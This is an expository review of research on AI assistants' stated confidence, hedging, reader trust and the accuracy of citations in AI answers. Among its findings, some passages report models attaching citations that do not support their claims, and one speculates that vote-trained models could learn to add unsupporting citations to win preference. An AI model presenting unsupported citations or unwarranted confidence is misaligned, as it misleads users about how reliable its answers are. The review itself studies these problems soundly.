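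Answers given with low stated confidence can also be correct. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked models to name who wrote a text without searching the web. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. That group includes answers with much higher stated confidence, so the result doesn't show how often a stated 25% was right, but a user who ignored everything below 50% might have missed correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5's ratings of how familiar it was with a writer also tracked its accuracy. It correctly attributed 92% of the stories by writers it rated as well known to it, and under 2% of the texts by writers it rated as unknown.

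Some older chatbots were far more confident than their results justified. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which a version of Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. Progress since then has been uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing every answer and stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,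 was one of Google's newest models.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may partly reflect a model's willingness to commit to an answer, as well as the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) of Google DeepMind tested eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would receive it, or to replace it with "I don't know".

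Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities predicted the decision and correctness about equally well, and they separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did (AUCs of 0.62–0.80, against 0.51–0.68).

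The gap of 0.16 could arise even if stated confidence were simply a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below 60%, the estimate would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could account for and tested the remainder. It still predicted the decision to commit, with a median AUC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

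This test is less decisive than it looks, because noise that affected both the stated confidence and the later decision would produce the same result. The difference matters little to a user, since under either explanation part of the stated confidence reflects what the model will do with its answer, not whether the answer is right. Measurements of internal activity support this view. In Google's Gemma 4, a probe applied just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUC of about 0.94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUC of about 0.66. When Kumaran altered the activations along a direction tied to stated confidence, the model's rate of abstaining changed.

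A model's willingness to commit to an answer is still of some use to users, because every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. In reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. But stated confidence can be nearly useless in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also cites work showing that a model's activations represent calibration and stated confidence along separate directions, so a model can have usable information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

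### What token probabilities represent

A signal may predict correctness for an incidental reason. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), also largely from Google DeepMind, asked whether the difference between two answers' logits reflects the evidence or is just a preference that happens to accompany right answers. Using a method from animal research, they had models make simple visual judgements, such as which of two patches had more contrast, and controlled how strongly each image favoured one answer.

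If the logit difference measures the evidence, four things should happen. As the evidence for an answer grows, the model should choose that answer more often, and the difference should grow too. Among equally hard images, a larger difference should go with more right answers. As the evidence gets stronger, the difference should widen on right answers. It should shrink on wrong ones, because strong evidence leads to a mistake only when some quirk of the image pushes the model's internal reading to the wrong side, usually by a small margin.

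All four patterns appeared in three visual tasks and one memory task. In the contrast task, Qwen 2.5 7B's logit difference rose steeply with the strength of the evidence when the model was right (slope 8.08) and fell when it was wrong (−1.11). When models could abstain, the answers they gave were almost all correct. In complex visual reasoning, a larger logit difference still went with more correct answers after controlling for difficulty, but the full pattern disappeared. The evidence that token probabilities have a principled meaning therefore comes from tasks much simpler than most of what people ask an assistant to do.

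### Agreement among repeated answers

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, probes and agreement on the same questions. They crossed five small Qwen2.5 models with six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics, which made 30 cells. To separate calibration from discrimination they used a standard breakdown of the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier}\approx\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

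Here $\bar y$ is the share of answers that are right. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of similar confidence, so a low value is good. Resolution, in this statistical sense, is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and $\bar y$. It is zero if answers with high and low confidence are equally likely to be right. All three sources were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly:

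| Source | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence but cost about ten times as much. Agreement also had the worst calibration error, so a developer who compared the signals only on that measure would have picked the least useful one. Stated confidence did well on calibration error because, after adjustment, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy regardless of the answer.

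In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than agreement between repeated answers did. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Sonnet 5, while agreement with three further answers had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.79. All three further answers agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight. Repeated questioning measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can consistently repeat a mistake it learned in training.

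Several differences could account for the conflict. Meyer and colleagues used much more capable models, whose stated confidence may be better, and their AUCs rest on fewer than ten errors per model. Three further answers also allow only four levels of agreement, while ten allow many more. Agreement probably helps most with models whose stated confidence barely varies, but neither study tested that directly.

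Both studies found that stated confidence depends on how the researcher asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request, for example by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. A product that showed only answers above that threshold would have shown or withheld those answers depending on how it worded the request.

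The small models in the other study were far less consistent. Their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.13 with their choice among five confidence labels. They stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Ghosh and colleagues also offered them a bet on each question, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. Someone who is 90% sure expects to gain 0.7 points by answering, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90.

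### Why calibration fails to carry over

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests but underconfident on easy science questions. The researchers then built a test in which only the difficulty changed. The models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex, who had reached a given age, would die, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a one-year margin, they stated an average chance of 34%, when the true chance was 10%. For a 20-year margin, they stated 81%, when the true chance was 92%.

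Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Reasoning models showed it much less. Their stated confidence correlated with the true chance at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

The effect needs no fault in the signal itself. Take again the assistant that sounds sure on 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Suppose a developer measures it on questions of which it answers 70% correctly, and accordingly displays "87.5%" beside sure answers and "25%" beside hedged ones. The assistant then meets easier and harder questions, but sounds sure at the same two rates:

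| | Easy questions (90% right) | Original questions (70% right) | Hard questions (50% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure answers that are right | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Hedged answers that are right | 56.3% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Average confidence displayed | 77.5% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Error in the average | 12.5 points too low | None | 12.5 points too high |

The AUC is 0.80 in all three columns, so the signal ranks answers equally well in each, and only its conversion to a percentage fails. If this were the only problem, a developer could repair the percentages by measuring accuracy on the new questions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this repair on thirteen models that grade other models' output. Over 1,176 transfers between subject areas, the change in accuracy was a poor predictor of how badly the old conversion would fail, and the same change could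 accompany opposite results. The correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, and 0.09 when a second model had written the output.

The signal itself must therefore change too, and studies of the other sources of confidence support this. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence read from activations carried over between similar sets of questions but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one method based on token probabilities did worse than the unadjusted probabilities on a new set of maths questions.

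A confidence threshold can also be too cautious when it is applied to new questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) chose a threshold on one set of questions to keep errors among the answers given below a limit. On a second set of multiple-choice questions, a Llama model with that threshold answered 29%, compared with 70% when the threshold was chosen on the second set. When a threshold was transferred between two sets of open factual questions, no answers met it.

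Training can improve calibration. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that confidence learned from mathematics carried over to factual questions. *CALIBER* also trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, although clear errors remained. Neither result shows that stated confidence tuned on test questions will stay calibrated on the questions users ask.

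A more accurate model's stated confidence still needs to be checked. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used several models to extract facts from police reports of car crashes. Claude Fable 5.1 found 98% of the facts that were present, and 96% of those it reported were correct, yet its probabilities failed a test of calibration. The best-calibrated model was not the most accurate one. Claude Fable 5 had been close to calibrated on Sánchez's documents, so a good result for one version on one task is weak evidence about the next version or task.

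A confidence percentage in a product is therefore an average over the questions, the wording of the request and the model version that the developer used to tune it. It can match the average accuracy and still be wrong for nearly every user. If half of the assistant's questions come from the easy column above and half from the hard one, 87.5% of its sure answers are right, which matches the displayed figure. But a user who asks only hard questions gets sure answers that are right 75% of the time. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer lost three times what a right one gained, acting on answers with 75% accuracy brings no net gain on average.

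## What readers infer from an assistant's wording

Most answers from an AI assistant come without a confidence figure, so the reader has to judge from the wording alone whether the answer is right. A model's internal confidence, the probability it computes for its answer, may be a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but the model may still write every answer in the same assured style. The reader then can't tell from the wording which answers are more likely to be wrong.

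### How much a default explanation tells the reader

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence fails to reach the people reading its answers. They recruited 301 people in the United States and used three models that are now out of date. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the researchers used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's internal confidence. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

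The researchers chose questions from across the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so participants saw more doubtful answers than an ordinary user would. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of the larger pool they came from. The researchers had each model explain its answers, and showed participants the question and the explanation but not the internal confidence. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right.

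The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. Readers reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers of the exam answers also trusted them far too much. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not noticeably better at judging the answers.

The set-up may exaggerate the loss a little. Steyvers and colleagues gave each model its answer and told it to explain that answer, so the model argued for it. An assistant that answers freely may sometimes hedge unprompted. But the researchers conjecture that something similar happens in ordinary use, because a model that has committed to an answer tends to continue with text that supports it.

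### Sounding sure, and writing more

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal confidence. They combined each of these three levels with three lengths: a full explanation, a short one, and just the answer with its level of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Each question appeared in all nine styles about equally often, so differences between styles could not come from the questions.

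Readers took the wording as intended. For all three models, they trusted "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less, and "not sure" answers least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements.

The researchers had set the length without regard to whether the answer was right, so length should not have affected trust. Long explanations also did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for bare statements. Someone who sees only an answer and a randomly chosen level of certainty can do better than chance only by using their own knowledge or their sense of how hard the question is. Much of the 0.59 to 0.60 that readers reached with default explanations may therefore have come from the same sources rather than from the explanations.

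### Matching the wording to internal confidence

If readers respond to "sure" and "not sure", a developer could make those words informative by choosing them according to the model's internal confidence $p$. Steyvers and colleagues tested this rule:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

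For GPT-3.5, $\theta_1$ was 0.65 and $\theta_2$ was 0.75, so the model would say it was not sure of any answer it gave a probability of 65% or less.

They went back to the judgements from the second experiment and kept only those in which the reader had happened to see the wording this rule would have chosen. They did not run a new experiment with the rule.

| | Internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
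|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2: AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini: AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini: calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Matched wording recovered roughly a third to two-thirds of the lost AUC. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same judgements. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with default explanations. Another 81 people read the default explanations rewritten in the three tones, and the gains were similar. Neither test could show how people respond to an assistant that always matches its wording to its confidence, because participants saw many mismatches.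 Without them, participants might have relied on the wording either more or less heavily.

### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

Participants who saw exam questions also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. Participants were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was itself right 52% of the time, and 45% of the time with PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time. When they changed an answer, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

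Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers but did not improve their own. Most did not know the subject, so when they doubted an answer, they had no better one to offer.

The assistant in the earlier example hedges on 28 of 100 questions, and 25% of its hedged answers are right. Suppose each question has four options, and the reader knows nothing except how much the tone is worth. When the assistant hedges, the other three options share the remaining 75%, so each of them is also 25% likely to be right, and switching gains nothing. What the signal is worth depends on what the reader can do about a doubtful answer:

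| What the reader can do with a hedged answer | Right answers per 100, ignoring the tone | Right answers per 100, using the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to one of three other options | 70 | 70 |
| Switch to the only other option | 70 | 84 |
| Look up the right answer | 70 | 91 |

The participants had to choose one of four options and were told to use only their own knowledge and the model's response. A person who could have consulted a textbook, asked a colleague or left the question blank would have gained from the same wording. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with a similar result. People accepted an AI system's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the system.

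### Hedges on answers that are right

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedging directly with a newer model, GPT-4.1. In their task, a person who can see a target pattern tells the model which puzzle pieces to place, and the model chooses from 24 easily confused pieces. They had 210 people in Britain read recorded exchanges and say whether they would accept each placement. The four groups in the table could not see the board, but another group could. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

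| What readers saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, readers could not tell right placements from wrong ones at all (AUC 0.50) and thought the model sounded very confident. The precise description helped because readers could compare it with the person's request, though it did not change how confident the model sounded.

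In the third row, the researchers used the correct solutions to put hedges on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones, which no product could do. In the fourth row, they used a signal a developer might have. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were spread widely. This put hedges on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. Hedged placements were therefore right 31% of the time, compared with 36% for all placements, so a hedge gave readers almost no information about whether a placement was right.

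Readers reacted to these hedges anyway. They accepted 49% of the 13 right placements that had a hedge, while people who read the same messages without the hedge accepted 87%. For the 29 wrong placements, readers accepted 41% with the hedge and 57% without it. At these rates, the hedges would lead a reader who judged all 42 placements to reject about five more right ones and about five more wrong ones. These estimates are rough because they rest on few placements, and the researchers did not test the drop from 87% to 49% for statistical significance. Losing right answers would matter more with an assistant that is usually right. On the easy questions in the earlier example, hedged answers were right 56% of the time, so a reader who dismissed all of them would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

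The phrasing of a hedge can also affect how much people rely on an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" had less effect. Later papers disagree about whether people's own answers improved. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve accuracy, whereas Poelitz and colleagues report that acceptance fell but accuracy did not improve.

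Newer models seem to offer few hedges unprompted. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the recorded instructions, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were somewhat informative, since it asked on 22% of the turns that had led to a wrong placement in the original recording and on 11% of those that had led to a right one.

### Numbers in place of words

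A number is more precise than "somewhat sure", but experiments with numbers have had mixed results. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, along with answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, half of them wrong. One group also saw the model's uncertainty about each answer as a percentage. That group answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for people who saw no score, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who saw scores were also slightly less confident in their own answers (4.09 compared with 4.25 on a five-point scale). The researchers suspect that the scores too often showed high confidence in wrong answers. They had deliberately kept poor scores in to reflect what current methods produce.

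Scores can also discourage people from checking answers. A third group saw a diagram that broke each answer into claims and gave an uncertainty score for each one. They clicked the links supplied with an answer for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores. Perhaps they felt the claims had already been checked.

Explaining an AI system's uncertainty does not seem to add much. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the system's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. Explaining why the system was uncertain changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system.

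People can learn to correct a misleading number if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether a simulated AI was right, going only by its stated confidence. They learned the truth after every judgement. When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a well-scaled AI. Li and Steyvers describe a person's reading of the number with a formula, where $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the probability the person gives it of being right:

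$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is sensitivity to the stated figure. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes the figure at face value. The average person started with $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$. They read a stated 50% as about 65%, a stated 90% as 89% and a stated 10% as 29%, so they raised the figure mostly when the AI expressed uncertainty. After each round, $b$ and $w$ moved in proportion to the gap between $v$ and what actually happened.

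When the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. It seems much easier for people to rescale a confidence figure than to give up the idea that a confident source is more likely to be right.

The conditions for learning were unusually good. The simulated AI's confidence was so informative that a perfect judge could have been right 97% of the time, and the feedback was immediate. Real users rarely get either. In Ventura, Katzke and colleagues' *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), 418 people in Britain rated 15 predictions from a system that looks for skin cancer, each with a cancer score and a reliability score, and never found out which predictions were right. Their trust was no better calibrated at the end than at the beginning. Their ratings of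 individual predictions were reliably better only when an introduction had shown them that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result.

### Medical advice

Wording may matter less when readers can judge the advice for themselves. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 pieces of chatbot advice on chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers had labelled eight pieces as confident in tone and seven as tentative. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale, and their ratings averaged 4.9 for the confident advice and 5.0 for the tentative advice.

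The ratings followed accuracy much more closely. The five pieces of wrong advice scored between 3.9 and 4.3 for sounding confident, and the ten accurate pieces scored between 4.8 and 5.8. Participants' opinion of the advice probably affected how confident it sounded to them. Most people know something about heartburn, and 77% rejected the statement that it is never dangerous. Fewer rejected the suggestion that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% thought it accurate.

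This contradicts Steyvers and colleagues less than it may seem, because their readers mostly could not judge the content and so had more reason to rely on tone. Denecke and Gabarron's evidence is also weaker, because they did not vary tone and accuracy independently, showed the advice in a fixed order, and did not check that the tentative versions read as tentative. A "probably" in an otherwise direct answer is a much milder hedge than "I am not sure".

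Useful medical information can also fail to reach the user in an ordinary conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to assess medical scenarios, some with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others by whatever means they normally used. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and did worse than people without one.

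Users often left out symptoms when they talked to the models. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One user explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may prompt users for missing symptoms more often, but a user who gets several suggestions will still need some sign of which one to believe.

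A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" appears beneath right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help readers tell them apart. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of using chatbots for health information. Across 500 people, the cards reduced trust by a little under half a standard deviation, and cards specific to health reduced it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who enjoy analytical thinking less. The study did not test whether people's decisions improved.

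## Citations and displayed reasoning

Readers can check an assistant's citation by opening the page and seeing whether it supports the claim. They can also check displayed reasoning, the step-by-step explanation that many assistants show with an answer, by working through the steps. They have no way to test a confident tone. Citations and displayed reasoning are therefore good evidence for readers who check them. For other readers, they are only part of how the answer looks, unless enough people check, and developers lose enough when the checks fail, to keep bad citations and reasoning rare.

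Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and, as before, acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 3. It attaches a citation to every answer, and the cited page supports 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Because every answer has a citation, having one is no evidence that an answer is right, and a reader who acts on every cited answer loses an average of 0.20 per question. A reader who opens the page and acts only if it supports the answer will act on 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones in every 100. That earns an average of 0.45 per question, minus the effort of checking.

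### How citations affect trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over them. The researchers found the cited pages by searching Google for the finished answer, so GPT-4 had not used them. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers substituted random pages taken from other participants' questions.

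Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. People trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones.

The results don't establish the claim in the researchers' abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 for random citations over none. The paper doesn't test whether that gain differs from zero. Its only direct comparison is between answers whose random citations people had checked and answers without citations. The checked answers averaged 7.55, slightly lower than those without citations, and this difference too could be due to chance. This comparison also sets people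 who were suspicious enough to check against everyone who saw no citations.

The lower trust in random citations is hard to explain. Random and valid citations looked the same until the reader hovered over the number, and people did that for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). To pull the average down by 0.27 points, those answers would have had to score nearly 3 points lower than the rest, but the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average cited answer. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between the people in the two groups, especially as the analysis treated ten ratings by one person as if ten people had given them.

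Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, on nine questions about public affairs. Adding links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and by more among people without a college degree. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust.

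This was a mild test, because the other links in the answer still worked and a reader had to open the right one to notice anything. An unplanned case in the same experiment was more telling. Google's own answer about government policy to fight inflation included higher spending and lower taxes, which fight deflation, and it linked to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". This was one of only three questions, out of nine, where links clearly raised trust.

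Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied people's choices between answers to their own questions. Visitors to a public website typed in a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks. They estimated how citations went with preferences using a standard model of paired choices:

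$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\beta d)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $d$ is how many more citations answer A has than answer B, in standard deviations, and $\beta$ is the weight that best fits the votes, estimated at 0.21. Between two equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would therefore win about 55% of the time.

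For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim beside it. The weight was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a response with one standard deviation more of either would win about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

These are correlations, and people may have preferred an answer with many irrelevant citations for other reasons, such as its length. People can also prefer an answer without believing it. Still, the votes are consistent with Li and Aral's experiment, in which readers didn't react to a bad link. A model trained on such votes could also learn to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

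### Marking doubtful statements

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting, which could direct readers to the statements most worth checking. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content online and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. The researchers assigned the colours themselves after looking for evidence online, so the colours did not come from the model's internal confidence.

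Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.16 points. Li and Aral conclude that it lowers trust whether the confidence shown is high or low, but no participant saw green highlighting alone. Each answer had one highlighted version with both colours and one with only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower in the orange-only version. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, that difference accounts for nearly all of the average fall, and answers with both colours were trusted about as much as answers with no highlighting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that signs of high confidence lower trust.

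Lower trust is also the right response to an orange mark on a doubtful statement. The researchers asked only about trust in the whole answer, so they can't tell whether people doubted the orange statements or the answer in general. Participants who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each question than those who didn't, which suggests that the colours did not prompt them to investigate. Similarly, people in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment clicked on fewer sources when a diagram showed an uncertainty score for each claim.

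Readers also responded to an uninformative signal. Some answers included a line stating what percentage of users had found such information helpful, but the researchers had drawn the percentage at random. Trust was 0.21 points higher when the percentage was between 65 and 95 than when it was between 5 and 35, more than twice the effect of adding links.

### What readers would find if they checked

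Most links in AI answers lead to real pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examines conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated to researchers, and reports that only 1–2% of the cited links were invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a higher rate, 3–13%, for commercial models and for research agents, which search the web at length and write a report.

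A citation may link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, using a language model to judge each citation in their reports. For the 11 leading commercial models, 94–100% of the links worked and 81–96% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. A reader who checked only that the links worked would therefore miss most of the failures.

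Google's AI Overviews did better in an audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 popular searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. For another 7%, no cited page mentioned the claim, and for the remaining 4%, a page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with one another. One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the page it cited said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

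The 11% failure rate is an upper limit, partly because the researchers could not read the social media posts and videos that many overviews cited. If those sources supported every claim they could have, the rate would be about 5%. Weather forecasts and school closures had also often changed by the time the researchers collected the pages.

The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports on an analysis that the start-up Oumi did for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 test questions and found that 91% of the answers were right in February 2026, but that more than half of the right answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. Google objected that the test contained errors. The gap between Oumi's result and the better one from Xu and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Oumi counted whole answers and Xu and colleagues mostly counted claims. Only 42% of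 the overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit had support for every claim.

| Setting | Claims that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews (Xu and colleagues) | 89%, probably more |
| Research reports by 11 commercial models (Onweller and colleagues) | 39–77%, depending on the model |
| Research agents in an earlier test (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*) | 78–94%, depending on the system |

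The rates vary partly because some researchers count more strictly than others. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, including support in broader terms than the claim. Onweller and colleagues also tested models that are no longer the newest, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Still, the rates differ so much between models and tasks that the presence of citations is a poor guide to whether the sources support the answer.

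Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sources and the share of supported claims were largely independent. A reader who sees a respected newspaper in the list without reading the article therefore learns little about whether the claim is supported.

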